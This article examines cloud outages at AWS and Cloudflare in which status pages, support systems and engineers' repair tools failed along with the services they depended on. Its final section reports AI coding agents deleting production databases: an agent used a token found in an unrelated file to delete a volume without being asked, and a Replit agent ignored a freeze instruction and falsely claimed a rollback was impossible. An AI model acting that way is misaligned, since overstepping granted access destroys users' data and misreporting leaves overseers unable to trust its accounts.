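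This delay matters more because, by default, home computers and unmanaged professional ones scan for a fix only once. If none is ready, Windows directs the user to other recovery options. The first computers to crash in a new outage would probably scan before Microsoft had written a fix. Their users could start another scan later from the recovery menu, but they would have to know that option existed. Administrators can set up repeated scans, and Ameser recommended one every 30 minutes for up to 72 hours.

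The recovery environment also needs a network connection, either by cable or over Wi-Fi with a common type of password protection. Administrators can store the network's credentials in advance. A laptop on a hotel network that requires a login through a web page might not be able to connect. Microsoft describes the feature as being for Windows 11, which would exclude servers like the 40,000 that Delta had to reset.

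Encryption also remains a problem. Miller warned that organisations still need to manage their BitLocker keys and that someone will probably still have to attend to individual computers. The feature can deliver the fix to a computer with a locked disk, but an organisation whose only copies of the keys are on crashed servers could face the same loop as in 2024.

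## AWS in 2017, 2021 and 2025: status pages, monitoring and support that failed with the service

CrowdStrike's own servers kept working during its 2024 outage, so the company could tell customers what had happened and how to repair their computers. In several AWS outages since 2017, however, the tools Amazon uses to inform customers, take their requests for help and diagnose faults depended on the systems that had failed. AWS removed the dependencies it discovered, but later outages exposed others.

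### A status page that needed the storage service

On 28 February 2017, an AWS engineer investigating a slow billing system entered part of a command incorrectly and removed too many servers from S3, the storage service where many websites keep their files. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the error occurred at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time and left S3 unable to serve requests in the Northern Virginia region, a group of AWS data centres.

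AWS's public dashboard shows the health of each service with a coloured icon. Staff change the icons through a separate administration console, which needed S3, so during the 2017 outage AWS could not update the status of any individual service until 11:37. In *Amazon S3 down*, De Bruyn (2017) passed on AWS's notice that it had repaired the dashboard. Earlier in the same mailing-list discussion, the engineer Byron Ellis had reported a complete S3 outage at his company and several others while the status page was still green.

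Staff could still edit the banner at the top of the dashboard and post on Twitter. They used the banner to warn of high error rates in S3 and everything that relied on it, and tweeted that the S3 problem was preventing the dashboard's colours from changing. GeekWire, which reproduced both messages, also noticed that some outage-tracking websites were down.

Customers needed the dashboard to find out whether the fault was their own or Amazon's and then to decide whether to switch to a backup, though AWS's engineers did not need it to repair S3. Switching takes work and may leave recent data behind, so it makes sense only if the outage is likely to last. A green icon suggests that the fault is in the customer's own software.

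Dave Bartolletti, a storage analyst at Forrester, thought AWS had responded well overall but had taken "a bit too long" to update its status page. In eWeek's *AWS's S3 Facility Hit by Outage, Many Services Disrupted*, he advised customers to set up their systems to switch automatically to another location when they detect an S3 fault. They would then not have to wait for AWS to announce one.

AWS changed the administration console to run across several regions. This should protect it from another S3 failure in Northern Virginia, as long as staff can reach the console in one of the other regions.

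### Why S3 took four hours to restart

S3 recovered slowly because two large subsystems needed a full restart, a problem unrelated to the dashboard. The command had removed servers supporting an index that records where every stored object is and a placement system that finds space for new ones. Both subsystems lost so much capacity that restoring the servers alone would not have reversed the command's effects.

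AWS had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since. Restarting the index and checking that its records were intact took longer than engineers expected. Customers could read some of their files again at 12:26 p.m., but S3 did not work normally until 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command.

AWS changed the tool behind the command to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave a subsystem below its minimum capacity. AWS also brought forward a plan to divide the index into smaller parts, called cells. A fault in one cell should affect fewer customers, and engineers can test restarting a cell much more easily than restarting the whole index.

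### A backup tool that staff rarely used

On 25 November 2020, AWS again had trouble updating the dashboard. The posting tool needed Cognito, a login service, which was failing because of an outage in Kinesis, a service that processes continuous streams of data. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) explains that Cognito used Kinesis only to analyse how customers used Cognito. Engineers had designed Cognito to store this data temporarily if Kinesis was unavailable, so anyone reviewing the design would have had good reason to believe that Cognito could run without Kinesis. But the long outage triggered a bug in the storage code that tied up Cognito's servers.

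AWS had a backup tool with very few dependencies for posting to the dashboard. The tool worked, but it required more manual steps and support staff did not know it well, so some early updates were late. AWS responded by training its support engineers on the tool regularly.

Kinesis needed more than a rollback to recover. AWS had added servers to the group that receives customers' requests. Each server in the group keeps a thread, a separate line of work within a program, for every other server, and the additions pushed all of them over the thread limit set in the operating system. Engineers began removing the new servers as a precaution before they knew the cause, as Google's rule of rolling back first recommends. They still had to restart the many thousands of existing servers, at a few hundred an hour. They confirmed the cause at 9:39 a.m. and restored normal service at 10:23 p.m., almost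 13 hours later.

### A standby region behind a congested network

AWS runs customers' programs on its main network. A separate internal network carries monitoring, internal DNS, authorization services and part of the control plane of EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. AWS (2021) reported that at 7:30 a.m. Pacific time on 7 December 2021, an automatic increase in one service's capacity caused many programs on the internal network to open connections at once, which overwhelmed the devices that join the two networks. An old bug stopped the programs from waiting longer between attempts, as they should have, and their retries kept the devices congested.

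AWS had partly kept its 2017 promise by giving the dashboard a standby region, but network congestion interfered with the switch to it. AWS was posting updates successfully by 8:22, 52 minutes after the trouble began, compared with two hours in 2017.

The support centre also relied on the internal network, so customers had trouble opening support cases from 7:33 a.m. until 2:25 p.m. AWS described the outage in a single banner on the dashboard because all the problems had one cause, but later learned that some customers had struggled to find this information.

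For seven hours, customers could not change their entries in Route 53, AWS's DNS service, although existing entries continued to work. A company that planned to send its users to another region by editing a Route 53 entry could not have done so even if AWS had announced the fault promptly. Many customers also had trouble logging in to the AWS console for the region, and CloudWatch, which they use to monitor their own programs, was delayed.

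### Repairing the network with little monitoring

AWS's operators lost their real-time monitoring data as soon as the congestion began. They checked logs instead, found errors in internal DNS, and moved the DNS traffic away from the congested paths. By 9:28 DNS was working again, but the congestion continued and the monitoring data was still missing.

The operators then isolated the heaviest sources of traffic, switched off some services and added network capacity. This went slowly, partly because the systems they used to install changes also ran on the internal network. They were also cautious because many customers' programs were running normally and a hasty repair could have broken them. The devices fully recovered at 2:22 p.m., nearly seven hours after the congestion began. AWS did not say when its operators identified the cause, so the time spent on diagnosis cannot be separated from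 the time spent on repair.

In September 2015, the part of AWS's DynamoDB database that tracks where data is stored became overloaded. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, several attempts to add capacity failed because the overloaded servers could not process the administrative requests. Engineers eventually paused the other requests so that their own could get through. OpenAI's engineers faced much the same problem nine years later.

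Monitoring bought from another company may fail in the same outage. The Stack's *AWS Support will no longer fall over with US-EAST-1, after architectural rebuild* lists Datadog, Splunk and New Relic, which all sell monitoring, among the companies that reported problems during AWS outages in 2021. The article also quotes Adrian Cockcroft, who warned in 2018, when he was a vice president at AWS, that monitoring systems often run in the same data centre or cloud region as the systems they monitor, so both can fail together.

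### Whether to move the status page elsewhere

Ryan Scott Brown, a software developer, argued after the December outage that AWS should host its public status page on another company's servers. The Stack's *AWS admits support resilience issues, and vows architecture rebuild* also quotes a reply to critics from Giorgio Bonfiglio, an AWS employee. Bonfiglio wrote that AWS had decided after the 2020 outage to redesign the dashboard but had not finished when the next outage happened, and that the dashboard's dependencies made it complicated to move outside AWS.

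Brown's proposal would help with outages like the one in 2017, when staff knew S3 was failing but could not change the status icons. It would have helped less in December 2021. AWS admitted that the loss of monitoring had delayed its understanding of the event, and it would still have had to wait for that information before updating a page on someone else's servers.

A working status page can also be uninformative. After an outage of up to eight hours in September 2021, The Stack found that the top of the dashboard read "No recent events". Readers had to scroll through more than 680 rows to find the small yellow triangle that marked the problem.

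AWS promised a clearer dashboard and a support system that "actively runs" in several regions. A system already running in several regions has less to switch in an emergency than one that relies on a standby region, which is useful only if the switch to it works. AWS introduced the new dashboard in February 2022 (AWS, 2022). In August, it launched a support website that it said "ensures you can always contact AWS Support" (AWS, 2022). The Stack confirmed that AWS was using both new designs by the end of that summer.

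Despite the promise, support failed again in June 2023, when Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, broke down in Northern Virginia. AWS reported that requests to open or view support cases may have failed for 11 minutes and that customers could not reach support by phone or chat for almost three hours. In *"Plus ça change"?*, The Stack asked why the rebuild had not prevented this.

AWS attributed the delay to "dependent services" without naming them. One may have been Amazon Connect, its call-centre product, which uses Lambda and failed at the same time, although Connect recovered about an hour before support did. The rebuild still seems to have been worthwhile, since customers regained access to support cases in minutes instead of nearly seven hours.

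Monitoring was still a weakness in July 2024, when part of Kinesis failed, logs went missing and Lambda customers could not tell whether all their programs were running. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* adds that some customers' containers stopped working because, under the default setting, they waited until they could deliver their logs. The setting prevents the loss of log entries, but it allowed a logging failure to stop otherwise healthy programs.

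### Automation that could not repair its own records

The October 2025 outage began in the automation that maintains DynamoDB's DNS entries. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a plan listing the equipment that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run in separate locations and apply the plans in Route 53. AWS had given the Enactor few dependencies so that it could help with recovery "in any scenario".

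AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* traces the fault to an unlucky sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest.
3. The delayed Enactor did not repeat its check. It reached the entry for DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
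4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are far out of date, and deleted the old plan that was now in use.

The deletion removed every numeric address from the entry, so programs could no longer look up DynamoDB. It also left the records inconsistent, which prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, even a correct one from the Planner. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one or two, but all three depended on the same records. Operators had to repair the records by hand.

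The fault appeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers traced it to DynamoDB's DNS at 12:38 a.m. By 1:15, temporary measures had reconnected some internal services and "repaired key internal tooling that unblocked further recovery". AWS did not name the tools, but its wording implies that the outage had disabled something engineers needed for the repair. They finished restoring the DNS information at 2:25, an hour and 47 minutes after finding the problem.

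EC2 took much longer and did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the DNS repair. Its management software can start new virtual servers on a physical server only if it has a current record, called a lease, for that machine. Many leases had expired during the DynamoDB outage. When the software tried to renew them all, the work took so long that renewals timed out and joined the queue again. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the management servers, which cleared the queues. A backlog of network settings then delayed recovery further.

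Other automatic repairs hindered recovery. Health checks on AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, began using new virtual servers before those servers had received their network settings. The checks failed on some healthy equipment, and the automation took it out of service, returned it after the next successful check and sometimes removed it again. Engineers restored the missing capacity at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic failover. Automation in Redshift, a database product, tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired but could not start new ones while EC2 was failing. Some customers' databases remained unavailable until the early morning of 21 October.

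AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans.

### Wrong account data blocks the support centre

This time the support centre switched to another region as planned, but customers still could not open, view or update support cases for nearly three hours. A subsystem that supplies account information was returning invalid data, which caused the support centre to deny access to legitimate customers. AWS had designed the support centre to bypass this subsystem if requests to it failed, but these requests succeeded, so the bypass did not take effect.

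Some customers also had trouble logging in to the AWS console, including for regions outside Northern Virginia. As in 2021, this could have made it harder for customers to move their work to a healthy region.

| Outage | Channel | Why it failed | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Status of individual services | The administration console needed S3 | 2 h |
| November 2020 | Usual dashboard posting tool | Its login service failed with Kinesis | Not published |
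| December 2021 | Dashboard updates | Congestion impaired the switch to the standby region | 52 min |
| December 2021 | Support cases | The support centre needed the internal network | 6 h 52 min |
| June 2023 | Support cases | Services that relied on Lambda failed | Up to 11 min |
| June 2023 | Support by phone and chat | Services that relied on Lambda failed | 2 h 49 min |
| October 2025 | Support cases | A subsystem supplied invalid account data | 2 h 52 min |

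### Why each fix left another dependency

AWS has not reported the same dependency disabling one of these channels twice, which suggests that its fixes dealt with the faults it knew about. Those fixes did not prevent the next failure, partly because the dependencies failed in different ways. In 2017, S3 was unavailable. In 2020, Cognito could tolerate a short loss of Kinesis but not a long one. In 2021, the network was slow, and in 2025 the account subsystem responded quickly but incorrectly.

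A simulated outage like those in Meta's BellJar would probably have revealed that the dashboard depended on S3. To find the later faults, engineers would also have had to test long outages, heavy congestion and false data. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, and each new service adds more.

The public record probably makes these tools look less reliable than they are. AWS commits to publishing a summary only after an outage with broad and significant effects, so smaller incidents in which the dashboard and support centre worked well may leave no detailed account. Events in 2026 add little evidence, because drone strikes and a cooling failure, not faulty changes, caused the AWS outages listed in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

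Other large providers have had similar trouble, including Google, which struggled to keep customers informed in 2019. Customers can partly protect themselves by monitoring their programs from outside the provider's network and by preparing an automatic switch to a backup. The switch has to work without a new login, a DNS edit or a call to support, because AWS customers have lost all three during outages.

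## Cloudflare in 2025: emergency access that ran on Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. When its network failed on 18 November 2025, many customers could not log in to move their websites off Cloudflare, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was also failing. The company's engineers had a similar problem, since they reached their repair tools through Cloudflare's own security products. Cloudflare has since built other routes to those tools, but it has reported using them only in drills.

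### A new file every five minutes

A change to database permissions more than doubled the length of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The oversized file spread to machines around the world and crashed the proxies that handle customers' traffic.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) why engineers took so long to recognise the fault. Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes from a database that it was updating one part at a time. Staged rollouts usually make faults easier to find, but this one made the network fail, recover and fail again, because the file was faulty only when the request reached an updated part of the database.

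Engineers suspected a large attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page also went down. Cloudflare hosts that page entirely on other companies' servers, as critics had urged AWS to do, and the page's failure turned out to be a coincidence.

| UTC | Event on 18 November |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic begins to fail |
| 11:32 | Engineers start investigating |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two important services around the failing proxies |
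| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the bot file triggered the outage |
| 14:24 | They stop new files and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | Most traffic is flowing normally |
| 17:06 | All services are working |

The engineers had to stop the automation first because it could have replaced a good file with a bad one within minutes. They then put an earlier version of the file into the distribution queue by hand and forced the proxies to restart. This worked quickly because only the proxies had crashed. The machines running them could still receive files, unlike the Windows computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed.

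The main recovery came 53 minutes after engineers concluded that the file was the trigger. Full recovery took another two hours and 36 minutes because some services had entered a bad state and needed restarting, and returning traffic put extra load on others.

### Customers locked out of the dashboard

During an outage like this, a customer may want to send visitors straight to its own servers. If Cloudflare manages the customer's DNS, the customer normally makes that change in Cloudflare's dashboard. The dashboard's login page uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is a person or a bot. Turnstile did not load, so most customers could not log in. Those who already had a session open, or had given their software an access token, could still get in.

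The first lockout lasted from 11:30 to 13:10. It ended after engineers let Workers KV, a storage system that parts of the dashboard depend on, bypass the proxies. Between 14:40 and 15:30, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard and locked customers out again. The second lockout probably did less harm, since most websites were back by then.

Cloudflare had seen the same dependency fail five months earlier. On 12 June, a fault at an outside cloud provider disabled much of Workers KV. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) lists three ways of logging in to the dashboard, all of which failed. Logging in with a password needed Turnstile, signing in with Google needed Workers KV, and company single sign-on needed Access, which checks people's identities before letting them reach private systems. The remedies it lists focus on Workers KV and the products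 that relied on it, and do not single out the login page.

Customers can reduce this risk by using more than one DNS supplier, as an expert quoted in Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) advised. A customer that can change its DNS outside Cloudflare can redirect visitors without logging in to Cloudflare, but its website loses Cloudflare's protection against attacks until the customer switches back.

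### How long the staff lockout delayed repairs

In December 2025 Cloudflare announced a "Code Orange", a programme that takes priority over all other work at the company. *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from tools they needed during both the November outage and a shorter one on 5 December. Circular dependencies sometimes slowed the repairs too. Cloudflare had emergency "break-glass" access, but only a handful of people could use it, and only for some of the tools.

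Cloudflare has not published how long this delayed its response in either outage. In the November timeline, new logins through Access failed widely until 13:05, about half an hour before engineers settled on the bot file as the cause. The failed logins therefore probably slowed the diagnosis more than the rollback. Other barriers may have lasted longer, but after the diagnosis they could have delayed the main recovery by at most 53 minutes.

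Firmer figures are available for two earlier outages. In one, in October 2023, a fault in a release tool disrupted Workers KV, and engineers decided to roll back. Their first attempt used the same faulty tool, and traffic began to fail on a large scale. They could not log in to the normal rollback tools because logins went through Access, which relied on Workers KV. Cloudflare (2023) attributed the 21 minutes before the successful rollback to this dependency. Engineers used break-glass access to restore the previous version by hand.

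In February 2025 an employee handling a complaint about a fraudulent website accidentally switched off R2, Cloudflare's service for storing files. Engineers found the cause in about half an hour, but the administration tool for switching R2 back on depended on R2. According to Cloudflare (2025), the engineers had to call in an operations team with deeper access, and that team began the repair 11 minutes after the tool failed.

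| Outage | What blocked engineers | Delay to the repair |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Access needed Workers KV | 21 min |
| February 2025 | The administration tool needed R2 | About 11 min |
| November 2025 | Security systems and circular dependencies | Not published |
| December 2025 | Security systems | Not published, but at most 21 min after the alert |

After the 2023 outage, Cloudflare promised a rollback process for Workers KV that would work when Access was down. It may have kept that promise, since the later lockouts involved other services and tools. But repairing one dependency left others in place, as it had at AWS.

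### A quick reversal in December

On 5 December, engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, popular software for building websites. They released the main change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle it, so they switched the tool off through a separate system that updates every server within seconds.

They did this with a "killswitch", a tool for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule, which had helped in earlier incidents. Nobody had used it on this type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had been in the older proxy for years. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends killswitches but warns that every reliability feature adds complexity and can therefore cause new kinds of failure.

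Cloudflare (2025) reported that the change went out at 08:47 and alerts followed at 08:50. Engineers reverted it at 09:11, and all traffic was normal a minute later. The fault was easier to diagnose than November's because the errors were steady and began just after the engineers' own change. The servers could also still receive new settings.

Of the outage's 25 minutes, 21 passed between the alert and the reversal, and the access problems caused some of that delay. The instant configuration system spread the fault everywhere, then delivered the correction almost as fast. Cloudflare therefore has good reason to keep a fast route for corrections while slowing down ordinary changes.

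### Customers who restored their own service

The dashboard kept working during the outage of 20 February 2026, and some customers that bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare used it to repair their service. Cloudflare announces those addresses to other networks through BGP.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traced the fault to a new clean-up program. The program should have requested a list of address blocks awaiting deletion, but it left one value blank, and the server returned every customer's blocks instead. The program began deleting them at 17:56. By the time an engineer stopped it at 18:46, about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks were no longer reachable through Cloudflare.

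Recovery depended on how much the program had deleted:

- Most affected customers had lost only the BGP announcements. From 19:19, Cloudflare advised them to switch these back on in the dashboard. Engineers restored many others, and about 800 blocks were back by around 20:20.
- About 300 blocks had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Customers could not restore these from the dashboard. Engineers had to rebuild the settings and send them to every machine in the network, which took until 23:03.

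The last customers therefore waited more than four hours after Cloudflare had found and stopped the cause. Cloudflare did not publish how many customers repaired their own service. Some may not have known that they could, because the addresses appear to outsiders to be the customer's own. ThousandEyes noted that affected organisations might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source of the problem.

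The clean-up program was part of Code Orange, and Cloudflare had written it to replace a risky manual process. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) observes that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the incident. Another part of Code Orange would have let engineers quickly restore a saved copy of the network's working state, but it was not yet in use. Engineers instead had to recover the missing settings from copies of a database that mixed customers' choices with the state of the live network.

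### What Cloudflare had built by spring 2026

Cloudflare announced in spring 2026 that it had completed the programme. Engineers had reviewed the tools they need to monitor, debug and change live systems, then built backup authorization for 18 key services so that staff can still use them when the normal checks fail. New emergency scripts and proxies support these backup routes. Automation keeps the routes working, and more people can now use them.

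Small teams practised first, then more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering department on 7 April. Cloudflare also formed a team to keep customers informed during major outages, and that team practised too.

Cloudflare also made staff less likely to need the emergency routes. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses it if something goes wrong. It can handle both data files like the one in November and switches like the one in December. Cloudflare uses gradual release for most internal configuration changes.

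A proxy that receives an unreadable bot file should now keep using the old one or, if it has none, let traffic through without the bot check. Cloudflare has also written mandatory coding rules based on past incidents, and AI reviewers check all its code against them. One rule bans the shortcut that let the oversized file cause a crash.

### The security cost of wider emergency access

A backup route needs its own proof of identity that is as hard to forge as the usual one, or attackers will prefer the backup. Giving more people access also creates more accounts to steal and more chances for a mistake.

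After the R2 outage, by contrast, Cloudflare had planned to reserve the most powerful actions for a smaller group of senior staff and to require a second person's approval for unusual ones. The two policies are compatible if few people can switch services off and many can restore them. Those two permissions are hard to separate in practice, because a tool that can change live settings to repair a service can usually break it as well.

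Other emergency measures also weaken protection. During the June 2025 outage, Cloudflare used killswitches to stop Turnstile's failures from blocking visitors. While the killswitches were on, someone could reuse a valid proof of having passed the check, although a bot still could not obtain one by itself. Letting traffic through without a bot check will also let in some unwanted visitors.

The two measured lockouts lasted 21 and 11 minutes, which is a fairly weak reason to ease emergency access at a company that protects so many others. A stronger reason is the possibility of a longer outage in which the few people with emergency access are asleep or locked out themselves. Wider access is probably worth the risk if each grant expires quickly, alerts other staff and leaves a record. Cloudflare promised to maintain its security requirements, but it has not explained how the backup routes confirm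 identity or whether anyone must approve their use.

### Whether the new routes work in a real outage

Cloudflare's published evidence consists of drills, which should at least have taught engineers where the tools are and how to use them. How much more the drills showed depends on what Cloudflare switched off, and it did not say whether its April drill cut off Access or the network. Before the 2023 outage, Cloudflare had successfully tested automatic rollback, but when Access failed, engineers could not get the credentials the rollback needed. Meta's BellJar tests are meant to expose hidden dependencies of this kind.

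An earlier Code Orange, which Cloudflare began after a power failure at an important data centre, got a more demanding test when the same building lost power again less than five months later. Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)* (2024) calls the second failure a perfect test of the work.

By early December 2026, no comparable public incident had tested the new emergency routes. Cloudflare's list of post-mortems in August showed no outage since the programme ended, but the list may be incomplete because it omitted the February outage. On 20 November, outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues in EU region* (2026) recorded trouble with the dashboard in Europe while Cloudflare's security features kept working. outages.live's *Cloudflare Tunnel and WARP Registration Issues* (2026) recorded another fault on 3 December, which could stop customers from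 connecting new devices. Neither notice mentions engineers losing access to their tools, so these incidents provide little evidence of whether the emergency routes work.

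## AI agents that change and repair systems: the PocketOS deletion of 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, with one command. Cloudflare's engineers still had an earlier version of the faulty file during the November 2025 outage, but PocketOS seemed to have no recent version of its database because the backups appeared to have been deleted too. The company got its data back two to three days later because its hosting provider had a copy that PocketOS could not see.

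Companies also increasingly use AI models to diagnose and repair faults. If engineers come to depend on a model for repairs, it becomes part of the recovery path, and a model outage can slow them down.

### One command deletes the database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, published his account as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Some reports date the deletion to 25 April. According to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* (2026), that is the day Crane posted his account.

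The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, at the hosting company Railway.

The agent needed a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send a delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The API deleted the volume, which held live customer data, without requesting confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.

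When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user had not requested. It also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, and it may not reflect what led to the command. The rules are better documented, since Crane says they match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. Written instructions therefore did not prevent the deletion, and he argues that the API and the token system have to enforce such limits.

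### A token made for web addresses

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his company's services. He says that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token had unlimited permissions.

Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab disagrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment within a project, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token more access than necessary.

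Both accounts have some merit. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, whereas Crane wanted to limit which commands it could send. A token confined to the staging environment would probably have prevented this deletion, unless the two environments shared the volume, a possibility the agent mentioned in its reply. A token that could only edit web addresses would have prevented it whether or not they shared the volume.

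### How PocketOS lost its way back

Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's staff knew about this difference before the PocketOS deletion. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how, on 13 April, a customer trying to repair a database sent the same API command and picked the wrong volume. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's API documentation also warned that the command was permanent.

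The backups should have provided a second way to recover the data. According to Crane, Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and its documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Such backups can help if someone damages a few records, but not if a command deletes the volume.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it so that the rental firms could work again, but every later reservation was missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined within the past three months were still paying for PocketOS but no longer had accounts in its database.

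### How the data came back

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane had known the cause almost from the start, so nearly all the delay came from finding a usable copy and restoring it.

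Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case it loses a data centre, even for customers who have not set up backups. Abdelwahab explains that the API command deleted a chain of related records, which made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He does not say outright which copy Railway restored. It was most likely a disaster backup, but Railway might have found an ordinary backup whose files still existed after the records pointing to them were deleted.

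| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What could the token do? | Anything, like every Railway token | Anything in the account, though narrower tokens existed |
| What happened to the backups? | They were in the volume and went with it | They looked unavailable, and Railway also kept offsite copies |
| Could Railway recover the data? | No answer after more than 30 hours | Yes, all of it |

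Crane wrote his account before the recovery, which explains part of the disagreement. He had only the dashboard and Railway's documentation to go by, and both implied that the backups were gone.

If Railway kept disaster backups for everyone, the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April may have had one too. The employee who called that deletion permanent did not mention a backup. Perhaps no usable copy existed, or support staff did not know that engineers could retrieve it. Either way, customers could not plan on using a backup that they could not see or restore themselves.

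### What a 48-hour undo covers

Within days, Railway changed its API so that every deletion is now a soft delete that can be undone for 48 hours, and it also delays deleting the backups. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, an employee confirmed the grace period for volumes to a customer. With this change in place, Crane could have restored the volume himself soon after noticing the loss.

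The length of the window still matters. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, 48 hours will already have passed.

Soft delete of a volume also doesn't protect against deletions inside the database stored on it. In May 2026 a company that teaches science to children lost its bookings and financial records to DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, a command that removes a whole group of tables inside a database. The volume was intact, so Railway had nothing to undelete. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for a disaster backup. The reply on Railway's forum, in docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that the PocketOS safeguards did not apply because Railway could not undo individual database commands. The customer began trying to rebuild the data from the database's own log of changes.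 An AI agent with the database password could cause the same kind of loss.

Railway now advises customers to combine three kinds of backup for live databases. Volume backups save the whole disk. Point-in-time recovery returns a database to a chosen moment, which would help after a command like DROP SCHEMA. The third is an export that the customer makes, controls and can store elsewhere.

An outage at Railway showed why the export is worth having. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took the company offline, according to a note added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). A customer who needed to undo a deletion that day probably could not have reached Railway's dashboard, however long the grace period was.

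### A hidden copy at AWS

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, another customer, Alexey Grigorev, recovered a database from a copy he could not see. Grigorev is an engineer who runs an online course platform (Fortune, 2026). He described the loss in his newsletter, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment to match a written plan. Terraform keeps a "state file" listing the equipment it manages. On 26 February the deletion happened in these steps:

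1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing equipment as missing and began creating duplicates.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of equipment. The agent put that file into use, which he did not notice.
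4. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted everything in the old file, including the live database.

The database's automatic backups disappeared with it. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that did not appear in his console. They restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1.9 million rows in the table of students' answers alone.

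Grigorev blames himself as well as the agent. Claude had advised him to keep the new project separate from the course platform, but he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now runs Terraform commands himself and keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data. Before the deletion, he had assumed that a backup existed. The nightly restore is a much stronger test than checking that one does.

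### Replit in 2025 and UniSuper in 2024

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, had deleted his live database despite an instruction to make no more changes. He said the agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Someone who believed such a message could give up on recoverable data, or overwrite it by starting again. Asking the hosting provider is safer, though Railway's reply to the customer on 13 April suggests that even its staff may not know about every copy.

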